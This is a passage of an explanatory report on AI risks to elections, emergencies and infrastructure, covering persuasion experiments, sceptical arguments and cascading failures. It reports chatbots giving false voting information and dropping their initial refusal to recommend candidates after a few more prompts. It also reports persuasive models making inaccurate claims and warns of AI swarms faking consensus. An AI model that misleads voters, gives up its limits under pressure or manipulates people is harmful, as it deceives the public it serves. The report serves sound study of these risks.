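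Accuracy depended more on the service than on the question. Gardner reports that about a third of Claude's answers on how to vote contained false or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the two versions and found similar results. The exchange appears in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of McQue's NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

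NPR also asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five refused at first. After two or three more prompts, such as a remark that the user was in a hurry, four gave lists of candidates to voters who had described themselves as liberal or conservative. Anthropic said such requests made up about 0.01 per cent of its American conversations in one week of September.

An invented example shows how these errors might affect an election result. If 10 million people ask a chatbot how to vote, 5.9 per cent of them, or 590,000, get an answer that could mislead them. If one in 20 of those acts on it without checking, 29,500 people fail to vote. If 52 per cent of them would have voted for one party and the rest for its rival, the first party loses only 1,180 more votes than the second nationwide.

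The net effect would be larger if the errors mainly affected one group. In Gardner's data, 32 per cent of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English. A mistake on polling day could also be worse than a steady rate of errors, because a popular assistant might give everyone in a state the same wrong closing time.

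AI systems can also repeat one another's errors. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, analysed more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every American county. The chatbots invented races and misidentified candidates, often because they relied on inaccurate websites that also appeared to be partly AI-generated.

### What a conversation with AI does to opinions

The strongest evidence on belief comes from experiments in which people talk to AI models that try to change their minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared them with people who had no such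 conversation.

Models simply instructed to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and instructing them to supply facts and evidence raised the average to 10.6. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. About a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of one model's effect remained.

Two commonly feared factors did little to make AI more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, and a tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model added about 1.6 points. Training models to persuade mattered more. It made a model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as one version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. A developer that restricts its best models would therefore do little to keep persuasive AI away from a determined campaign.

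The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims. They rated 81 per cent as accurate, but the most persuasive models tended to be less accurate. When the researchers instructed a newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

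When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it did not become more persuasive, so it would be wrong to conclude that lies persuade better than truth. Persuasiveness depended on the number of claims, and a model that makes very many claims runs out of good ones. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes David Rand, who worked on both this study and a similar one about candidates, expressing the same view.

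The second study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), reports experiments around the American, Canadian and Polish elections and a ballot measure in Massachusetts. Each participant exchanged a few messages with a model that argued for one side. In the United States, a model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by about four points on a 100-point scale, while opposing voters in Canada and Poland shifted by closer to ten. Lin and colleagues describe these effects as larger than those of typical video adverts, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

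Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in their *Nature* commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that the chatbots made more false claims when they argued for right-wing positions, even when instructed to be truthful. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the results may not carry over to a real campaign.

Persuasive people might achieve the same thing, so an assessor also needs a human baseline. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had weeks of notice, about eight hours of paid research and cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more.

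The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants could also barely detect false information. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

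The same researchers tested behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and asking them to donate to Save the Children. Talking with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking with professional fundraisers. Persuasion can therefore lead people to give money, at least when the sum is very small and they can give it at once.

However, the effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

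### From opinions to votes

In a hypothetical election with 5 million voters, an AI campaign reaches 5 per cent of them. It raises its candidate's share of the vote among those people by 3 points, and half of that gain lasts until polling day.

*change in the total = 3 points × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.075 points*

That is 3,750 votes. If all of these people would otherwise have voted for the rival, the gap between the two candidates changes by twice that, or 7,500 votes. A change of this size would decide very few elections, although George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

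The calculation also overstates the AI's effect. A person whose rating of a candidate falls from 80 to 77 will nearly always still vote for that candidate, so a 3-point shift on an attitude scale changes fewer votes than a 3-point shift in vote share. The rival campaign can also use AI.

Reach could grow the most. If the share of voters reached rose from 5 to 40 per cent, the change in the total would be 0.6 points, enough to decide many close contests. But the conversations in the 2026 experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, so the campaign in the example would need about 58,000 hours of voters' time to talk to 250,000 of them. AI removes the cost of canvassers, but reach still depends on voters being willing to talk.

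Timing also matters. The effect of a conversation held in the last week has little time to fade, whereas a conversation held ten months earlier might keep only about a seventh of its effect. In the example, that would leave a change of about 0.02 points.

### The sceptical case

Several researchers predicted before the 2024 elections that fears about AI and misinformation would prove exaggerated. In *Misinformation reloaded*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) examined how generative AI might make the problem worse by increasing the quantity, quality and personalisation of false content.

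More false content makes little difference if people do not look at it. The internet already holds far more false claims than anyone could read, and most people see few of them. The number of people who want such material and have time for it limits its reach, so a hundredfold increase in supply might mostly give the same small audience more to choose from.

Improving the quality of misinformation may add just as little. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, which summarises the paper, explains that a real photograph with a false caption works well enough and that polish can even make a message seem less authentic. Personalisation requires data about people and a way to reach them, and a language model supplies neither. The later experiments found only a tiny benefit from tailored arguments, which supports the sceptics on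 this point.

Demand for false claims also explains why belief in them and exposure to them often go together. People tend to seek out and share claims that flatter their side. In *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, the security expert Bruce Schneier describes sharing as a form of social signalling. When someone shares a fake video of a politician they already despise, the video may not have changed their opinion or the recipients'. An analyst who sees that believers have watched more fakes than other people could easily conclude that the fakes caused the belief, when believing led people to watch the fakes.

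Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that a government will learn more by studying why people want misinformation than by counting how much of it AI produces. Simon and Altay likewise argue in *Generative AI and elections* that people are a greater cause for worry than AI systems.

The sceptics' case has survived a hard test. American elections still worked even though spending on AI adverts rose more than 3,000-fold in two years. The sceptics made their prediction beforehand, so it deserves more credit than an explanation devised afterwards.

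However, they may have partly misjudged the reason. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to flatter their own side, because deception carries legal and reputational risks. If so, laws and social pressure have helped keep the danger small, and it could grow if those weakened or if the people using AI had no reputation to lose.

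### Where attention may not be the limit

The sceptics mainly considered posts, pictures and videos that compete for attention, whereas users start conversations with chatbots themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, and some of them ask about politics. The company behind a popular assistant therefore already has the kind of audience that a campaign would have to find.

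The main threat in this case would come from a developer that slanted its own model, a government that ordered it to, or an intruder who altered it. Any of them could give a great many people the same small push over several years, and repeated conversations might offset the fading of the effect that the experiments found. No experiment has lasted that long. Outsiders could find a large slant fairly easily by putting the same question to the assistant thousands of times.

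Fake crowds are another way around the limit. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warned about swarms, groups of AI agents that run many online personas at once. Older bots posted the same text repeatedly, but each agent in a swarm could keep a consistent character, join a community, respond to its members and coordinate with the other agents. The Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy* identifies the main danger as "synthetic consensus", the illusion that many people agree.

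For example, an online forum might have 200 regular members, of whom 60, or 30 per cent, support a proposal (these figures are again invented). If a swarm adds 100 convincing accounts that all support it, apparent support rises to 160 out of 300, or 53 per cent. Members who judge what is normal by what others seem to think will see a majority that does not exist, even if no single post is false or especially persuasive.

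In the article, 22 researchers warn of harm but do not measure it. Platforms could look for agreement that is statistically unlikely among independent people, and they can make accounts harder to open. Real communities also contain people who know one another offline, which limits how far a fake majority can spread. But the usual evidence that exposure to false stories is low is not very reassuring here, because a fake majority could mislead members of the forum who never see a false story.

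A third concern is that people will stop believing true evidence. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts fear voters will doubt what is real as well as fall for fakes. Knowing that convincing fakes exist is enough to cause this doubt, even without seeing a particular one. A politician caught on a genuine recording can then call it a deepfake.

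Chatbots are of little help in identifying AI-generated media. Ahmed reports that in tests the Brennan Center ran between February and August 2026, chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had created the material themselves. The persuasion experiments did not measure the loss of shared evidence. To do that, researchers would have to show people genuine recordings and track over several years how many they reject.

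The 2026 midterms offer some evidence of what turns doubt into institutional damage. Open Measures' *After the Vote* describes thousands of accounts that treated real power cuts and machine errors on election day as proof of fraud. The rumours largely faded after President Trump said that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. He later cast doubt on the voting machines, but Open Measures did not see the rumours revive widely online, or any disruptive action offline.

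In 2020, by contrast, Trump refused to accept his defeat, and on 6 January 2021 his supporters attacked the Capitol. Neither the rumours of 2020 nor those of 2026 needed AI. The contrast between the two years suggests that the behaviour of political leaders affects this last link more than the quality or number of fakes does. An assessor judging whether false information could bring down a democracy should therefore spend at least as much time on who certifies the results, and what happens if they refuse, as on deepfakes.

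### False orders during a disaster

Election campaigns last months, so opponents and journalists have time to answer false claims. In a flood, people may have an hour to decide what to do, and a false claim can lead them to make a fatal mistake even if it doesn't change their opinions for long.

In another invented example, a town of 40,000 people has to evacuate, and someone circulates a forged recording of the mayor saying that the danger has passed. It reaches 30 per cent of residents, and a quarter of those, or 3,000 people, believe it and stay. If officials correct the message in time for 80 per cent of them to leave, 600 remain. If one in 20 of those dies, the forgery results in 30 deaths.

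If a cyber-attack has also disabled the phone network, the correction might reach only 20 per cent, in which case 2,400 people remain and 120 die. Losing the official channel has quadrupled the deaths, even though the forgery is no more convincing than before.

AI would make the recording easier to produce, and could generate versions in several languages that name local streets. The added effect is uncertain, because disaster rumours spread easily without AI. PolitiFact cites Schneier's judgement that AI did not drive the falsehoods about federal relief after Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024.

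Control of a trusted channel may matter more than how realistic the false information is. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent a missile warning to phones across the state, and officials took 38 minutes to correct it. The message was plain text but came through the real alert system. Many people took shelter as a result, but public order did not break down.

A false order could therefore kill dozens or even hundreds of people, which would pass California's numerical threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. It is hard to see how one could kill millions. The attacker would have to deceive people in many places during many emergencies, and the public would become more suspicious after the first few.

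### A forged message in a military crisis

The sceptical argument is weakest when the audience is a few leaders. They are already paying attention, and a forgery has to deceive them only until they give an order.

False information has reached a minister of a nuclear power before. In December 2016, a website published a made-up threat by Israel to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the report was false, and nothing further happened. The forgery was not sophisticated, and even attributed the threat to a man who was no longer Israel's defence minister.

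The case shows that false information can be produced, reach its audience and be believed without any help from AI. It also shows that much more has to go wrong before anyone dies. Pakistan and Israel were not in a military confrontation, Asif only wrote a message, and there was time for a denial. To start a war, a forgery would probably have to arrive during a crisis, fit what the leaders already feared, and get past the officials and intelligence services who check such reports.

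AI could make the deception harder to detect, for example by imitating a general's voice in a live call. It could also produce several forgeries that seem to confirm one another. Armed forces authenticate orders with codes, which a cloned voice does not supply. But leaders also respond to news reports, calls from allies and public anger, which are not authenticated this way. In March 2022 a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. The forgery was crude, Zelensky denied it at once, and it had no visible military effect.

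A nuclear exchange that a forgery helped cause would pass every threshold for a catastrophe. Nobody has the data to estimate how likely that is, and experiments on voters don't help, because a general with an intelligence staff is in a very different position from a survey participant. An assessor should examine what checks are made between receiving a report and giving an irreversible order, and whether there is always time to carry them out. Most of the risk comes from the weapons and the crisis, so measures such as a reliable direct line between governments would be useful even if AI forgeries never improved.

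### Why surveys rank the risk so high

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount. Experts in the 2025 Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of false information causing a catastrophe within five years at 12.8 per cent on average. But the measured effects on elections are small, and even the large effects found in experiments mostly fade.

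The surveys and experiments differ partly because they measure different things. An experiment measures how one conversation changes one opinion, while a survey respondent may be considering a decade of declining trust, a forged order in wartime and a stolen election together. The average effect of a message is also a poor guide to the rare case in which it reaches someone whose reaction at that moment could cause serious harm.

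Visibility probably inflates the ratings as well. Many people see fakes every week, but few see a water company's unpatched controllers. People also tend to think others are easier to fool than themselves, a pattern psychologists call the third-person effect, so someone who has never fallen for a deepfake can still be sure that millions of others will.

Neither the high ratings nor the small effects settle how much a government should spend. A panel would be more useful if it gave separate estimates for a changed election result, deaths from a false emergency message, and a military attack provoked by a forgery. Its members could then disagree about specific outcomes, and governments could compare the estimates for at least the first two with a growing number of real cases.

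## How infrastructure failures start and spread when AI is involved

Attackers can use AI against power grids and water companies, but power grid operators and water companies also use AI, so a failure can begin without an attacker. In December 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sorted these dangers into three categories, which the GAO describes in its audit of the sector assessments.

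| CISA's category | Has happened | Still a projection |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks using AI | One person with an AI coding tool stole data from hospitals and emergency services (2025) | Attackers use AI to cut off a region's power |
| Attacks on AI systems | Protesters in San Francisco disabled driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets (2023) | Intruders feed false readings to AI software that helps to run a grid |
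| Failures of AI design or use | Driverless taxis entered a closed stretch of a Californian freeway (2026) | An AI controller makes an error that blacks out a city |

The incidents so far are far smaller than the projected ones. The traffic cones also show that an attack on an AI system may need no computer skills.

CISA's categories describe how a failure starts. They are a poor fit for an ordinary outage at an AI supplier, such as a fire in its data centre, because nobody has attacked anything and the AI has not malfunctioned. CISA does count deficiencies in "planning" as failures of design, so an analyst could include the outage by arguing that the customers should not have relied on one supplier. The categories also do not indicate how far a failure will spread, which depends on the links between systems.

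### Dependency, cascade and common-mode failure

A dependency is one system's need for something that another supplies, as a phone mast needs electricity. Dependencies can run both ways, as when the engineers who repair the grid need phones. In a cascade, a failure in one system causes failures in others that depend on it. A common-mode failure occurs when systems fail together because they share a supplier or flaw, and it can happen even if none of them depends on another.

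Cascading and common-mode failures need different precautions. A hospital can protect itself against a cascade from the grid by installing a diesel generator. But if every hospital in the country buys the same generator with a faulty controller, the next power cut will expose a common-mode failure. Some hospitals would have to buy a different model to prevent that.

The 2010 flash crash, the 2024 CrowdStrike outage and the 2025 Iberian blackout show how these failures work in practice. AI did not cause the outage or the blackout, and it is doubtful that the software in the flash crash counts as AI.

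### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*).

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update required the software to check 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When it looked for the missing one, it read past the end of its data and the computer crashed. The mismatch had existed since a February release, but earlier updates and the company's tests had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software had never needed to look there. CrowdStrike's product contains AI models, but the company describes the faulty content as "separate and distinct" from them.

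This was a common-mode failure, because computers at banks and airlines crashed from a shared cause and not from each other's crashes. Cascades followed wherever people needed the services those computers ran. In *Global IT Outage Impacts 8.5 Million Devices* (Gately, 2024), a Microsoft vice president explains that the effects were so broad because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services. A supplier's share of all computers is therefore a poor guide to how much damage its failure can do.

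Recovery took days. ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses* reports that more than 97 per cent of the affected software was running again by 24 July. CrowdStrike put the figure at about 99 per cent by 29 July, a shortfall within the normal weekly variation. ITPro also reports that the insurance specialist Parametrix estimates the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. The estimate does not cover smaller companies or the rest of the world.

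CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines. If the first group had contained 1 per cent of the affected computers, and the company had stopped there, the update would have crashed 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

A staged release, in which one group of companies gets an update before the rest, might work less well for an AI model than for ordinary software. A crash is obvious, but a new model that gives slightly wrong estimates of the pressure in water mains could run for weeks at the first group of companies without anyone noticing the error. To catch it before the next stage, the companies would have to compare the model's output with readings from separate sensors.

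### The Iberian blackout

Continental Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E (2026), the European association of grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel, which blamed a combination of factors, including generators that disconnected too readily and gaps in voltage control. AI was not among the causes.

Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to protect themselves. But many of them also help to hold the voltage down while they are running, so each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and led others to disconnect. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the sequence:

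| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The first three losses totaled 2,010 megawatts. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, Spain and Portugal then lost their entire load of about 31,500 megawatts, roughly 16 times as much.

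Two important defences failed to stop the cascade. Both countries had systems that automatically cut off some customers, which helps when a grid is short of power but cannot bring down an excessive voltage. Spain also had shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, but staff had to switch them on by hand. About 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff had no time to connect the rest.

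The failure then spread to other sectors more slowly. Internet traffic fell by about 90 per cent in Portugal and 80 per cent in Spain, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Iberian Outage Hits Telcos*. Portuguese mobile networks had batteries, and GSMA's *From Vulnerability to Resilience* reports that disruption to the networks did not peak until six to eight hours after the power failed. MEO had installed the most battery capacity, and at the peak its customers were half as likely to have lost service as one rival's customers and a sixth as likely as another's.

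After the 2025 blackout, restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. *Spain's 2025 blackout one year on* (2026), an article in the regional newspaper Euro Weekly News, mentions studies that found around 147 excess deaths in Spain over three days. Some of the people who died had relied on oxygen machines or ventilators at home. The article does not name the studies, so the number is uncertain, but even a power cut of less than a day can evidently kill people.

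### What the 2022 proposal said about the flash crash

In his post for the Foundation for American Innovation, Chaudhari gave the 2010 flash crash as an example of a failure that AI had already caused. He wrote that it "destroyed more than $1 trillion of financial value in minutes" because of "faulty algorithms". The two US market regulators investigated the crash, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their findings to 30 September 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes those findings at length.

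On the afternoon of 6 May, an investment company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell, each minute, 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The program's sales could therefore lead to more sales. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, its target for the next would be 1,800. If traders then resold contracts to one another and doubled the volume, the target would rise to 3,600, even though nobody new wanted to buy.

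Within 13 minutes the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the short-term traders who normally buy from sellers and resell to buyers never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, so they could not have absorbed a sale of that size. The most active of them, the high-frequency traders, did not change their trading pattern during the crash.

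The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and by 3:08 pm, 36 minutes after the sale began, most were close to their earlier levels. More than 20,000 trades had gone through at prices at least 60 per cent away from normal, so some investors could have lost a great deal. But the wider loss was temporary, and CNNMoney (2010) describes the crash as "briefly erasing" $1 trillion in market value.

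The phrase "faulty algorithms" is also misleading, because the selling program followed its instructions. The mistake was to give it no limit on price or time. That mistake was only one cause of the crash, since worries about European debt had already unsettled the market. In *Crash Cart*, his statement on the findings, Bart Chilton, a commissioner at one of the regulators, concluded that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton, 2010). The program also learned nothing from data, so it counts as AI only under a definition broad enough to cover almost any automatic control.

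The crash is still relevant to AI because it shows how programs that each follow their instructions can produce a cascade too fast for people to stop. It also shows that an automatic brake can work if it is designed for the right kind of failure. The five-second pause gave buyers time to return, whereas the automatic defences in Spain and Portugal were designed for a different kind of failure.

### A model of how losses spread

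Analysts can estimate how a loss in one sector affects others with the inoperability input-output model. Yacov Haimes and Pu Jiang developed it in 2001 from the economist Wassily Leontief's model of how industries buy from one another. A sector's inoperability is the share of its normal output that it cannot deliver, from 0 to 100 per cent. Haimes (2006), in *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems*, gives the equation as

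*q = A\*q + c\**

where *q* lists the total loss in each sector, *c\** lists the direct losses, and *A\** is a table of how much of each sector's loss passes to each of the others.

Suppose that there are only two sectors, power and telecoms. A storm directly disables 10 per cent of the power sector. Power also takes on 0.2 of any loss in telecoms, because grid operators need communications, and telecoms takes on 0.6 of any loss in power. (These coefficients are invented.) The equations are

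*power loss = 10% + 0.2 × telecoms loss*

*telecoms loss = 0.6 × power loss*

Replacing the telecoms loss in the first equation with 0.6 × power loss gives

*power loss = 10% + 0.12 × power loss*

*power loss = 10% ÷ 0.88 = 11.4%*

*telecoms loss = 0.6 × 11.4% = 6.8%*

Following the losses around the loop gives the same answer. The first 10 per cent loss in power reduces telecoms by 6 per cent, which reduces power by another 1.2 per cent, which reduces telecoms by another 0.72 per cent, and so on in ever smaller steps.

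The model can also represent a shared AI supplier. If an outage at the supplier directly causes losses of 5 per cent in power and 15 per cent in telecoms, the same coefficients give total losses of 9.1 and 20.5 per cent. An analyst who counted only the direct effects would miss almost half of the loss in the power sector.

In *Modeling Interdependencies of Critical Infrastructures after Hurricane Sandy*, Cimellaro, Crupi and colleagues applied the model to the New York area after the October 2012 storm. The model's simplicity makes it easy to use but also has drawbacks.

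The model passes on small and large losses in the same proportion, so it has no thresholds. To turn the first 6 per cent loss in Iberia into a total blackout, an analyst would have to multiply every loss by about 16. A 1 per cent loss would then black out a sixth of the peninsula, yet grids regularly lose a large power station without customers noticing. The model also gives impossible results for very large losses. If the storm in the example had disabled 90 per cent of the power sector, the equations would give a total loss of 102 per cent.

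The basic version also leaves out repair times, so it does not distinguish an hour-long outage from a month-long one. Researchers have built versions that track losses over time. *Dynamic Inoperability Input Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (2025) applies one to infrastructure that can be in several states, not just working or broken.

The coefficients also leave out backup power. With a coefficient of 0.6, a total loss of power would immediately cut telecoms output by 60 per cent, and output would then stay at that level. In Portugal, batteries delayed the worst of the disruption for hours, and some operators did much better than others, so no single coefficient could describe them all.

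Economists have also objected to the inoperability input–output model. Dietzenbacher and Miller (2015), in *Reflections on the Inoperability Input–Output Model*, regard it as a straightforward application of Leontief's method. Oosterhaven (2017), in *On the limited usability of the inoperability IO model*, is more critical, arguing that it neglects most of a disaster's positive indirect effects, such as extra sales for a rival whose factory is still open, and tends to overestimate the losses it does cover. He concludes that governments should not use it to decide which industries to help first.

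Haimes built the model on national statistics about what industries buy from one another, and these statistics can also make a dependency look weaker than it is. A phone company might spend only 2 per cent of its budget on electricity but be unable to operate without it. The same is probably true of a cheap AI subscription that a control room has come to rely on. Analysts can use the model to show that indirect losses matter, but to estimate their size, they need engineers who know what stops when a particular input fails.

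Experts notice different risks depending on whose viewpoint they take. In 2005, Haimes's centre asked roughly 60 specialists to list the risks to industrial control systems. They worked in four teams, one each for the viewpoints of attackers, operators, suppliers and policymakers. The teams' lists overlapped by less than 10 per cent, so an assessor who consulted only the operator team would have missed most of what the others found.

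### How far AI runs control systems

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the controllers in a pumping station. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published joint guidance on using AI in operational technology. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), sorts the uses by how close they are to the machinery.

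| Layer | What it contains | AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| Field devices | Sensors, valves and motors | They supply data for training predictive models |
| Local controllers | Devices that regulate one process | Small models spot anomalies, balance loads or help keep the process safe |
| Supervision of a process or site | Control-room screens and operating records | Models look for early signs of faults, predict maintenance and advise operators |
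| Business networks | Office computers | Language models and AI agents help with office work and analyse data from the plant |

Predictive models, which learn patterns from data, are typically used in the layers near the machinery, while language models are typically used in the office. AI is therefore mostly used for advice, although some local controllers already use small models directly. CISA's guidance lists established and potential uses together, so it doesn't show how many plants use AI in each way. At least one of the federal sector assessments that the GAO audited listed current uses, such as decision support, separately from future ones.

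An operator can acquire AI without deciding to adopt it. CISA notes that suppliers now build AI into some industrial devices, which may need an internet connection to work. It advises operators to demand details of the AI in each product, including where the supplier hosts the model, and to keep the ability to switch that AI off.

CISA warns most strongly about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment, because they can invent plausible but false information. It also warns that AI can link actions more tightly and so increase the risk of a cascade. For example, if a person checks each change to the pumps, they have time to spot a bad reading before the next station reacts to it. Software that adjusts every station within a second leaves no time for that check.

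AI can also cause trouble when it only gives advice and controls nothing. Suppose that a model monitors 1,000 pumps, two of which are about to fail. It identifies both but also raises false alarms for 3 per cent of the others. The staff receive about 32 alarms, of which 30 are false, and may soon stop checking them. Staff who trust the model too much may instead miss whatever it misses.

The agencies want operators to keep people involved in important decisions, set thresholds at which a plant stops using AI, and make sure the plant can return to ordinary automation or manual control. This advice is sensible but voluntary, so an assessor would need to find out how many operators have followed it.

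### Driverless cars as a small case

Driverless taxis already depend on AI for every movement, and each company's cars share much of their software. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Fortune reported these events in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

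Unlike human drivers, the taxis share software, so a mistake by one car at a closure is a reason to take every taxi in the country off the freeways, since any of them might do the same. The pause was a reasonable precaution but also a common-mode outage. It did little harm because the cars still served city streets and passengers could travel in other ways. A grid operator that had to switch off a flawed AI controller everywhere would need an equally good substitute to limit the harm.

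An earlier incident shows how a shortage of staff can make a failure worse. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from the company's staff. The staff could handle occasional requests, but the power cut affected a large part of the fleet at once. So many requests arrived that replies were slow, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

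### Whether a few AI suppliers are a single point of failure

People who worry about concentration expect many essential services to rely on a few AI companies, so that one failed model or bad update could disrupt them all on the same day. The CrowdStrike outage is good evidence for part of this argument, because a single supplier disrupted many sectors at once. The concern may also apply to customers who think they have diversified, since a hospital and a water company could buy AI products from different firms that rely on the same model or data centre.

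The counterargument is that people can take over when AI fails and that infrastructure adopts new technology slowly. Infrastructure companies mostly use language models in their offices, so a failure would delay reports and repairs but would not usually stop a pump. Many control rooms ran for decades without AI, and some of their staff still know how to run them that way. Ukrainian engineers restored power by hand within hours of the 2015 cyber-attack. CrowdStrike's customers also recovered, most of them within days.

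Whether people can take over depends on how much time they have. If a reservoir holds enough water for 12 hours and a crew can reach the pumps in three, manual control works as a safeguard. In Spain, staff had seconds to switch on the remaining reactors. An AI system that had to make decisions that fast would need an automatic backup that does not share its flaws, because people could not take over in time if it failed.

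The number of people who can take over by hand matters as well. A water company might have 40 pumping stations and ten crews, each able to run one station manually. If the AI at each station fails independently on 1 per cent of days, the company will practically never need more than ten crews. If all 40 stations instead rely on one supplier whose service fails on 1 per cent of days, each station is as reliable as before, but on three or four days a year 30 stations will have nobody to run them.

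Slow adoption of AI protects infrastructure only temporarily. Suppliers can add AI to equipment that operators already own, and each year without a failure makes it easier to justify cutting the staff who know the manual procedures. By the time an operator depends on AI for control, it may have lost much of its ability to run the equipment without AI.

For now, the reply is stronger than the concern about concentration, at least where AI only gives advice. A large outage at an AI supplier would probably be expensive and disruptive, like the CrowdStrike outage, but it is unlikely to cause deaths on a national scale while operators can still run their equipment without the supplier. The concern is much more serious where AI controls equipment directly, failure does harm within minutes, and neither people nor independent automation can take over at every site at once. Operators could test how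 close they are to that situation by switching off the AI at all their sites on the same day, since a drill at one site would not reveal a shortage of crews.

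## Choosing policies and warning signs without agreed probabilities

A minister may have to decide whether to pay for manual pump crews while experts still disagree about how likely an AI disaster is. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy, call this deep uncertainty. It exists when analysts do not know, or the people involved cannot agree on, how a system works, how probable the outcomes are, or how to value them. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that nobody can list every possible harm from the most advanced AI.

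A single probability can hide how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, but it could be as high as four in six if all the unseen faces have stars. Someone who had to give one probability might say a third, because one of the three visible faces has a star.

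Two experts could both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 per cent but have very different amounts of evidence. One might have evidence that weighs 25 per cent for and 75 per cent against. The other might have 0.1 per cent for and 0.3 per cent against, with the remaining 99.6 per cent unknown. Lohn wants officials to ask separately how strong the evidence is for an outcome and how strong it is against. If there is little evidence either way, spending on finding out more may be as useful as spending on protection.

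### The worst loss and the greatest regret

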